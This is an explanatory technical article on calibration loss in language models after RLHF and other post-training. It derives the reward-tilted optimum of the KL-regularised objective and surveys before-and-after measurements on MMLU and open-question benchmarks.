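# Calibration loss after RLHF: does reward tilting of the base model explain it?

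## What do calibration, RLHF and reward tilting mean?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given a question and four possible answers, it assigns a probability to each. The model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other probability. Models that have completed only the first stage of training are often close to calibrated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned such models into chat assistants, tends to worsen calibration, usually by making them overconfident. The standard RLHF objective has exactly one optimum, which is the starting model's distribution reweighted ("tilted") by an exponential of the reward, so one can ask what that optimum implies for calibration.

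### From raw text to chat assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token, a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Only the true conditional probabilities minimise the expected loss, a textbook result restated in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, the model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

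Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes that by training the model on example answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the answer count towards it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

RLHF then needs a reward. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

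P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is a logistic function of the reward difference. If the scores are equal, people prefer A 50% of the time. If A scores 1 higher, they prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 higher, 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The reward model learns what people prefer, so truth affects its scores only to the extent that the people comparing the responses notice it and care about it.

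In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes responses and a learning algorithm shifts its probabilities towards those with high reward. Several algorithms do this job:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises or lowers the probability of each sampled token according to whether the result beat expectations, which a further network, the value function, supplies. It stops pushing once a token's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value.
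- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the tilt formula for the reward, which expresses it through the policy's own probabilities, and could then fit the policy to preference pairs as a classification problem.

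Unlike RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gets its reward from a program that checks the model's answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and typically returns 1 or 0.

Developers now combine these methods. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek-R1 relies mainly on large-scale RLVR and adds preference reward models near the end. Comparing a base model with its released chat version therefore measures the combined effect of all post-training, including RLHF in the narrow sense.

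### Calibration and its error

Guo and colleagues define a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the fraction of its predictions made with confidence p that are correct is p. The model is overconfident at levels where that fraction is below p and underconfident where it is above p.

No finite test has enough answers at exactly 0.70, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over bins with each weighted by its share of the answers:

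ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Take an invented test of 100 answers and three bins of equal width:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 35 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

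The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14. Average confidence over the whole test is 0.65 and accuracy is 0.53, so the model is overconfident by 0.12 on average. The ECE is larger because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin, and ECE counts the size of each gap regardless of its direction. ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model would have an ECE of zero on this test if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.53. Researchers therefore often report AUROC as well, which is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

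### What "confidence" refers to

The definition above assumes a number called confidence. For language models, this number could be measured in at least three ways, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the literature similarly.

Answer probability comes directly from the token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, it might be the probability that the next token is "B", either raw or divided by the total probability of all the valid letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed it both ways for five small open models and found that the ECE changed by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral-7B on a sentiment task, where the ECE went from 0.891 to 0.066.

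Sampled confidence suits open questions, where the same answer can be worded in ways that have different probabilities, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". We ask the model the same question many times, group the responses by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer for grouping, then applies the ordinary definition of calibration to the shares.

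Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence in papers, is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. A common prompt requests a best guess and a probability between 0 and 1.

These numbers can differ widely. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than answer probability on the same questions. Llama-3.2-3B had an ECE of 0.085 when measured with its answer probabilities and 0.625 when measured with its stated confidence. On easier benchmarks, the gap between the two ECEs was mostly small and either one could be larger, so no fixed correction converts one kind of confidence into another.

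Measured calibration also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Average token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. With the bare question, the models were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. With the original prompt, they were overconfident in all 20. This is presumably partly because a chat model would rarely begin its reply to a bare question with the answer alone, so the low figure reflects phrasing as much as doubt. Changing the prompt shifted the comparison between token and stated confidence less in base models, which complicates comparing a base model with its chat version.

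### The tilted distribution

Write x for a prompt, y for a complete response, π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the one from which training starts. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The second term is a penalty for drifting. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, again over responses from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets its price. The reference is usually the SFT model, as Rafailov and colleagues note, and not the pretrained one. Any harm that SFT has done to calibration is therefore already in π₀.

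Now define the tilted distribution:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward as

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Put this into J, write out the KL penalty, and π₀ cancels:

J(π) = E[β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z(x) − β log(π/π₀)]

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · E[log(π/π\*)]

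J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives nearly the same proof, assuming that rewards have an upper bound and that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. The identity holds for every policy, so if a real network cannot represent π\*, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π\*), which may still be rather different from π\*.

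For two responses A and B the constant Z(x) drops out:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose only these two responses are possible, the reference model gives A a probability of 70%, and A's reward is higher by 1. The tilted model then gives A a probability of 72% with β = 10, 86% with β = 1, and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1, whether or not A is correct.

As β grows without limit, the exponential goes to 1 and the tilted model approaches the reference model. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward, and tied responses keep their relative proportions from the reference model. Dymetman's toy example has five outputs with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and a checker that accepts the first three. As β approaches zero, the probabilities of those three become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the other two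 fall to zero.

When β is exactly zero, however, the objective is just expected reward, and every distribution over the accepted outputs scores the same, including one that always produces the first. If a single response has the highest reward, the optimum puts all the probability on it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that a perfect reward and perfect exploration would not prevent it. A collapsed model gives each answer a probability of 1, so its ECE equals its error rate. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for collapse when a user wants only one good translation, but they argue that the model's uncertainty can be measured only from a full distribution.

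### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalises. Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt formula the same way, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the tilted distribution as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r/β) is that probability, so the tilted model is the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. At β = 0.1, the factor is the probability to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each passed the text. Training with the KL penalty is then variational inference, a standard technique that approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution within a manageable family.

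Bayesian updating keeps beliefs calibrated when the likelihood is right, but a reward fitted to human comparisons need not be a likelihood at all, let alone the likelihood that an answer is correct, so calling it "evidence" requires some care. Korbak and colleagues state that they take the reward model as given. They list ways it can go wrong, including disagreement among annotators, who agreed with one another only about 70% of the time in two early RLHF projects.

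Their more useful contribution here is probably to separate modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, from inference, which means getting a network to match it. Either can fail while the other succeeds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more cautious about inference. It accepts the Bayesian result for runs with an explicit KL penalty, but doubts that the result carries over to runs that limit drift by stopping early or through PPO's own constraint on step size.

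If training reached π\*, anyone with the reference probabilities and the rewards could use the tilt formula to calculate how confident the tuned model should be and check the result against measurements. The calibration loss might then follow from the tilt alone, even under a reward that ignores how confident an answer sounds. Alternatively, reward models and graders might favour confident answers, in which case the formula would hold but the rewards used in it would be at fault. Or training might end somewhere other than π\*, and the formula would not describe the tuned model. More than one of these explanations may be true, and they call for different remedies.

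## What have measurements shown before and after RLHF?

Most measurements of calibration before and after post-training use answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. A smaller number use sampled confidence on open questions.

### Base models on lettered questions

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU (four-option exam questions in 57 subjects), all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench (a large collaborative collection of tests), and a few smaller sets. The prompt labeled the options with letters, and the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to each letter with how often that letter was correct.

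The largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In almost all cases calibration improved with model size, and it improved further when five solved examples preceded the question (few-shot prompting). Accuracy and calibration error were not clearly correlated across the BIG-Bench tasks, so the model could be well calibrated on a task it did badly.

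Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found something similar in Pythia, a family of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. None of them did much better than chance on MMLU, yet ECE fell steadily as size grew. The larger models' confidence stayed in a lower and narrower range, as it should when a model is mostly guessing among four options.

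These good results depend on the format. If the prompt doesn't list the options, different wordings of the same answer split its probability, so Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated answers. Even with listed options, replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration. The largest model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it twenty solved examples didn't fix this. Base models seem to be good at comparing listed answers, which is a weaker ability than knowing whether any of them is right.

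The models did better when they judged one candidate answer at a time. Given a question, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The paper is mainly about base models, but it includes a short experiment on RLHF versions, which were badly miscalibrated until the researchers flattened the probabilities by raising the temperature.

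### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known comparison is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI grouped the answer options (A to D) from all the questions in a subset of MMLU into bins by the probability the model gave them, then plotted the share of correct options in each bin. The pretrained model's results lie close to the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. The post-trained model, labeled "ppo" in the plot, has an ECE of 0.074.

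An error of 0.074 may sound mild, but counting all four options makes ECE smaller than counting only the chosen one. Take a model that puts all its probability on one letter every time and is wrong on a fraction e of the questions. If only the chosen letter counts, its ECE is e. If all four count, a quarter of the entries have confidence 1 and accuracy 1 − e, and the other three quarters have confidence 0 and accuracy e/3:

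ECE = 1/4 × e + 3/4 × e/3 = e/2

GPT-4 scores 86.4% on the whole of MMLU, so e is 0.136, and a completely certain model with that accuracy would have an ECE of 0.068. The measured ECE is slightly higher. This suggests that the post-trained model's probabilities had lost most of their value as a measure of confidence, but the comparison is rough because accuracy on the subset may differ and the exact ECE calculation is unknown.

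OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions, the prompt, or the calibration of any checkpoint between the two models. It also withholds the training method and how it built the datasets. Nobody outside the company can use these plots to test the tilt formula, because that requires β and the rewards. They also can't tell how much of the change came from reward training, since the plots don't include an SFT checkpoint.

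The rise in ECE is unlikely to come from a fall in accuracy, which would make the same confidence too high. On the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average.

### Sampled answers to open questions

Lettered options are a narrow test, and people mostly ask chat models questions without them. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of sampled confidence on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in base and instruct versions. (An instruct version is one that has gone through post-training.) They used four question sets:

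- GSM8K, word problems in school mathematics
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, trivia questions
- SimpleQA, factual questions that its makers selected for being hard for older OpenAI models

Each model answered in up to three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. Every prompt contained five solved examples in the same style. The researchers drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, on up to 10,000 questions per set, and took the most common answer as the model's prediction. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids sharp bin edges.

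Base models that answered directly, in either a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and it didn't shrink with model size as it does on questions with lettered answer choices. Larger models may do better on those questions partly because they have learned to use the letters, though the experiments don't test this.

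Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, typically towards overconfidence, but calibration varied widely and some instruct models did fairly well on some sets. Accuracy limited how overconfident a model could be, since a model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.10 on average. Within that limit, better models weren't noticeably better calibrated.

With chain of thought, base models became underconfident on both mathematics sets. This happens because confidence is measured as the share of samples that give the most common answer. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but confidence is only 0.60. If this happens on almost every question, accuracy is close to 1 and confidence is far below it. Instruct models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on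 GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Post-training therefore generally made models overconfident when they answered directly, but not consistently when they reasoned first.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether models that can predict their own answers are better calibrated. For Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to a GSM8K question from the question alone, which does not require knowing the correct answer. Across the 15 combinations of model size and answer style, the models whose answers were easy to predict also had low calibration error. The chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in sentences did poorly on both measures.

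### Which stage does the damage?

Researchers need intermediate checkpoints to separate the effects of the post-training stages. The Zephyr lineage, for example, starts from Mistral-7B, goes through SFT and finishes with DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled confidence at each point and found that the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

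He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, had found a similar pattern in this lineage using lettered MMLU questions. Average confidence stayed flat during SFT and jumped at the DPO stage. The two groups used different questions and measured different kinds of confidence, so a quirk of one measurement is unlikely to explain the pattern.

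Results from other model lineages point more to SFT as the cause. He and colleagues also studied AlpacaFarm, which trains the original Llama 7B with SFT and then PPO, and found that confidence rose at both stages. Of all the tuned models they examined, only the SFT version of Mistral kept its base model's calibration. Vicuna was overconfident even though its developers used no reward training and only fine-tuned Llama on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT.

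The strongest evidence that SFT harms calibration comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained LLaMA-7B themselves. They compared two sets of instructions with example answers: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written seed tasks, and OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote. They measured ECE on ordinary next-token prediction, on the first token of names in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU. SFT generally raised ECE, and Alpaca raised it more than OpenAssistant did. Further passes over the data increased it again. On MMLU, however, one pass over OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated than the base model, and only later passes undid the improvement.

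Zhu and colleagues then ran PPO on the Alpaca model for three passes and found no significant further loss of calibration. This is limited evidence about RLHF, partly because the preference rankings came from GPT-4 rather than people and the starting model had already lost much of its calibration. More importantly, the PPO stage used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. In the same paper, SFT with LoRA also harmed calibration much less than full fine-tuning did, with ECE often changing by only about 0.001 during training. The PPO result could therefore reflect the use of LoRA as much as anything about RLHF.

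Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed a more recent Llama-3.1-8B lineage through SFT, DPO and RLVR. In their account, SFT first narrowed the distribution over the answer's first token. Preference training then widened the top token's lead over the other tokens, which moved wrong answers above 95% confidence.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) provides a cleaner test by changing only the training method and keeping the data fixed. It starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and uses data from seven benchmarks. SFT gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. GRPO improved accuracy but reached an AUROC of only 0.809, and DPO followed a similar pattern. The SFT data covered the tested tasks, unlike the general chat data in the Zephyr or Alpaca runs. The result therefore shows that SFT can produce calibrated confidence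 on suitable data, but it does not show how often ordinary SFT does.

Results can also depend on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before its chain of thought. After the chain of thought, its confidence was more useful for picking out reliable solutions than that of models trained with the other two methods compared.

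Measurements fairly consistently show that preference training worsens calibration, with Zhu and colleagues as the exception. The effect of SFT varies much more, apparently with the diversity of the data and the number of passes over it. Reward tilting can't explain any calibration loss during SFT, since that loss is already present in the reference model.

### How much of the loss comes from the measurement?

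Base and chat models begin their replies differently, which can distort a comparison of letter probabilities. He and colleagues separate two factors:

P(letter) = P(letter, given that the reply starts with a letter) × P(reply starts with a letter)

Suppose a base model would start its answer with an option letter only 40% of the time, and would choose B in 75% of those cases. The raw probability of B is then 0.30, even though the model strongly prefers B to the other options. He et al. call uncertainty about whether the model starts with a letter "format uncertainty" and uncertainty about which option it chooses "answer uncertainty".

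The tests covered Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and their tuned versions on seven tasks. The options were labelled "A" in one condition and "(A)" in another. With "(A)", much of the uncertainty about format falls on the opening bracket, so the probability of the letter after it more purely reflects the choice of answer. With plain letters and no examples, the base models were underconfident and gave most of their probability to replies that didn't start with an option letter. Five examples largely fixed this, and they made less difference when the options had brackets.

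The tuned models were overconfident in both formats, with and without examples, so format can't account for their overconfidence. If anything, format can make the calibration loss look smaller, because a base model given plain letters and no examples also has a high ECE.

The chat template is another suspect. This is the fixed wrapping of markers that tells a chat model which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Researchers normally test chat models with it and base models without it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on MMLU with the template and without it, using letter probabilities. These were their ECEs:

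| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. Accuracy rose at both steps, so the models became less calibrated while they got better at the test. The differences between families are large. Llama 3.1 70B lost little, while Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.421 with an accuracy of 58%, which is about what one would expect if it put nearly all its probability on one letter every time. (The paper describes counting all four options, but an ECE as high as the error rate fits a calculation on the chosen option alone.)

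The template seems to matter much more on open questions. Huang and colleagues asked five pairs of base and instruct models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each model wrote its most likely answer, and confidence was defined as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. ECE rose in all five pairs, for example from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.097 to 0.378 in Mistral-7B. The number of wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 grew by a factor of 10 to 35.

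They then repeated the test on three pairs, with and without the chat template, and counted these near-certain errors:

| Model | Base | Instruct, no template | Instruct, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights explain most of the increase in near-certain errors, but their own counts don't support this very well. Without the template, 51% of the increase over the base model remains for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama. The instruct models still make several times as many near-certain errors as the base models, so the weights do matter, but in two of the three pairs most of the increase disappears when the template is removed.

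These numbers have two further problems. First, predictable wording raises a geometric mean taken over all tokens. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is in real doubt, and a chatty answer contains more of the easy words. Second, accuracy fell by about 8 to 11 percentage points after post-training, unlike in the MMLU comparison. If Llama-3.1-8B's instruct version is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 0.72, against roughly 0.55 for the base model. In that case, confidence rose by about 0.17 and accuracy fell by about 0.10, so the fall in accuracy would account for more than a third of the new gap. Some of that fall may come from correct answers that the automatic string matching failed to recognise.

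Repeated sampling, which is less affected by the wording problem, also showed a loss. In 68% of the near-certain errors, the instruct models kept giving the same false answer across ten samples. A measure of how much the sampled answers differ in meaning separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, almost chance, in instruct models. This loss is worse than a high ECE because rescaling the confidence can't restore the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

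### Confidence in the model's own answers

Another measure of a model's confidence is P(True), the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether a given answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on base models' own samples, which the models found harder to judge than answers written by people. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% without examples in the prompt, but became reasonably calibrated with them.

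Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed each of the four options to every MMLU question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The model's "own" answers therefore included many it would not have chosen. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, P(True) was 0.158 higher on average, ranging from 0.070 higher for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B, and ECE was 0.098 higher on average. The effect was larger when the models stated their confidence in words or percentages.

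The effect also appeared on questions without listed options. P(True) was higher for the assistant's answers by 0.195 on GSM8K and by 0.075 on an open-ended version of MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret this as the model trusting its own process and assuming it had grounds for any answer it gave. That assumption would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but here the researchers had supplied it.

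The models' confidences remain incoherent when the answer is moved to the user's turn. Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. The average total was about 198% to 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence.

This ownership effect can inflate measurements taken by asking the model about an answer it has already given. It can't explain the GPT-4 plots or the MMLU table above, which use the probability the model assigns to the answer letter before it answers. The tests covered only instruct models, so they don't show whether post-training creates the effect or whether base models would behave the same way in a written dialogue.

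### Frontier models in 2026

Published calibration figures for the leading models are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. None reported calibration, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks. They describe the review as an illustration, not a full survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. They name the GPT-4 report as the notable earlier exception.

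Most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, so developers would only need to add a confidence score. Outside researchers can do some of this themselves, but they can't reproduce a comparison like the one for GPT-4 on a closed model because they don't have its base version. The ownership test included one proprietary model, GPT-5.2. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that its ECE under P(True) was 0.077 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than in the user's. They published only the differences for this model, not the two ECEs.

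## Why does pretraining produce calibration in the first place?

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. True probabilities are calibrated, and a model with the lowest possible loss would be too. But no real model reaches that loss. Many base models are well calibrated while getting a large share of questions wrong, so closeness to the true probabilities can't explain their calibration.

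A proper scoring rule isn't enough by itself either. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability that an item belongs to class 1. Two equally sized classes lie on a line, with class 0 spread evenly from −3 to 1 and class 1 spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of class 1 is 50% everywhere, but the best-fitting curve rises steadily across that stretch and passes through 75%. A model that always answered 50% would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

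### Calibration as a local optimum

In this example, changing the prediction to 50% wherever the curve gives 75% would lower the loss. Logistic regression can't make that change because the result would no longer be an S-shaped curve. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction based only on the predicted probability, such as replacing every 0.70 with 0.60, lowers its expected loss.

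Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. Its average log loss on those questions is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, without any new knowledge about the questions. Training to minimise this loss should therefore correct the overconfidence.

This kind of optimum is local, so both weak and strong models can reach it. This fits the finding that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer had well-calibrated sampled confidence.

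Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version using smooth calibration error, a measure related to ECE that avoids bins. For yes-or-no predictions under cross-entropy, if no gradual correction of limited size can lower the loss by more than ε, the smooth calibration error is at most √(ε/2). For example, if the best such correction would lower the loss by 0.005, the error could be as high as 0.05. The loss is rather flat near calibration, so training has to get quite close to the local optimum for the bound to be useful.

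A deep network might get that close because, unlike logistic regression, it can represent these corrections with a few extra layers. If a correction would noticeably lower the loss, more training or a slightly larger network should find it. Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that ordinary gradient descent finds such corrections, but they call this conjecture "informal and speculative".

The corrections must also lower the loss on new data. Older image classifiers fit small training sets almost perfectly, so a low training loss did not reliably mean a low test loss, and many were overconfident. Pretraining often uses each text only once, and Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. SFT often makes several passes over a small dataset, which may be why Zhu and colleagues found that extra passes made calibration worse, even though SFT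 uses the same loss as pretraining.

### Corrections for a model that writes text

A classifier outputs its confidence directly, but a language model assigns probabilities to strings. Its confidence in "Paris" is the total probability of all the strings that mean Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theory to this case by allowing any rule that maps strings to answers. Lettered multiple-choice options are a special case in which each answer has one string.

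For each question, let c be the model's confidence in its top answer, the one with the highest total probability. A correction, which they call a perturbation, uses a function τ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each confidence level. It changes the probability p(y) of each string y as follows, and then renormalises:

- If y gives the top answer, p(y) becomes p(y) · exp(τ(c)).
- If y gives any other answer, p(y) stays the same.

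Lowering a confidence of 70% to 60% requires τ = −0.44, which multiplies the probability of each string expressing the top answer by 0.643. The total for these strings falls from 0.70 to 0.45 while the total for the other strings stays at 0.30, and renormalizing gives 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. The different wordings of the top answer keep their relative probabilities. The correction is the same for every question with a confidence of 70%, whether or not the top answer is right.

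A model is perfectly confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such perturbation lowers its expected cross-entropy loss on that set (Theorem 7 in the paper). Confidence calibration concerns only the top answer's probability, so the probabilities of the other answers could still be wrong.

The case of two possible answers shows why the theorem holds. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be the share on which its top answer is right. After a perturbation with strength τ, the two probabilities are

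P(top answer) = c·exp(τ) / (c·exp(τ) + 1 − c)

P(other answer) = (1 − c) / (c·exp(τ) + 1 − c)

The top answer is right with frequency a, so the average log loss is

L(τ) = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c) − aτ + log(c·exp(τ) + 1 − c)

Differentiating with respect to τ gives

L′(τ) = c·exp(τ) / (c·exp(τ) + 1 − c) − a

which is the new confidence minus the accuracy. At τ = 0 it is simply

L′(0) = c − a

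If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, a slightly positive τ lowers the loss. If c equals a, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex in τ, no value of τ lowers it. The perturbation can use a different τ at each confidence level, so some perturbation lowers the loss unless c equals a at every level. The slope is the same with more answers or many wordings of each.

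Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar calculation without grouping strings by meaning. They multiply the probability of every string above a probability threshold by a factor s. At s = 1, the size of the loss's slope with respect to s is the gap between the total probability the model gives those strings and their share of the training distribution. A zero gap is a weaker condition than calibration because it involves only one threshold.

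### What the theorem implies for reward tilting

The perturbations have the same exponential form as the tilted distribution from RLHF, with τ in place of r/β. Suppose the reward is higher by Δ for every string that gives the reference model's top answer than for every other string, whether or not that answer is right. Tilting by this reward is then the same as a perturbation with τ = Δ/β.

If the reference model is calibrated, c equals a, and the slope L′(τ) is positive for every τ above zero. The tilt therefore raises the cross-entropy loss and makes the model overconfident. Accuracy stays the same because the top answer does not change. This conclusion is an inference from comparing the two formulas, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not prove it. It also assumes that the reference model is calibrated, which may not be true after SFT.

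Other rewards can leave the answer probabilities unchanged. A reward for polite wording does so if polite wording is equally common in the strings for each answer.

A reward can also carry information about the truth, in which case tilting can improve the loss and still spoil calibration. Imagine a calibrated model that is 70% confident on a set of two-answer questions, and a perfect checker that gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. With β = 1, tilting raises the probability of the right answer from 0.70 to 0.86 where the model was right, and from 0.30 to 0.54 where it was wrong. The average log loss falls from 0.61 to 0.29. Theorem 7 doesn't rule this out, because its perturbations depend only on the model's confidence and so treat both groups of questions alike. But the tilted model is no longer calibrated. It is underconfident, because its top answer is always right while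 its confidence is only 0.86 or 0.54.

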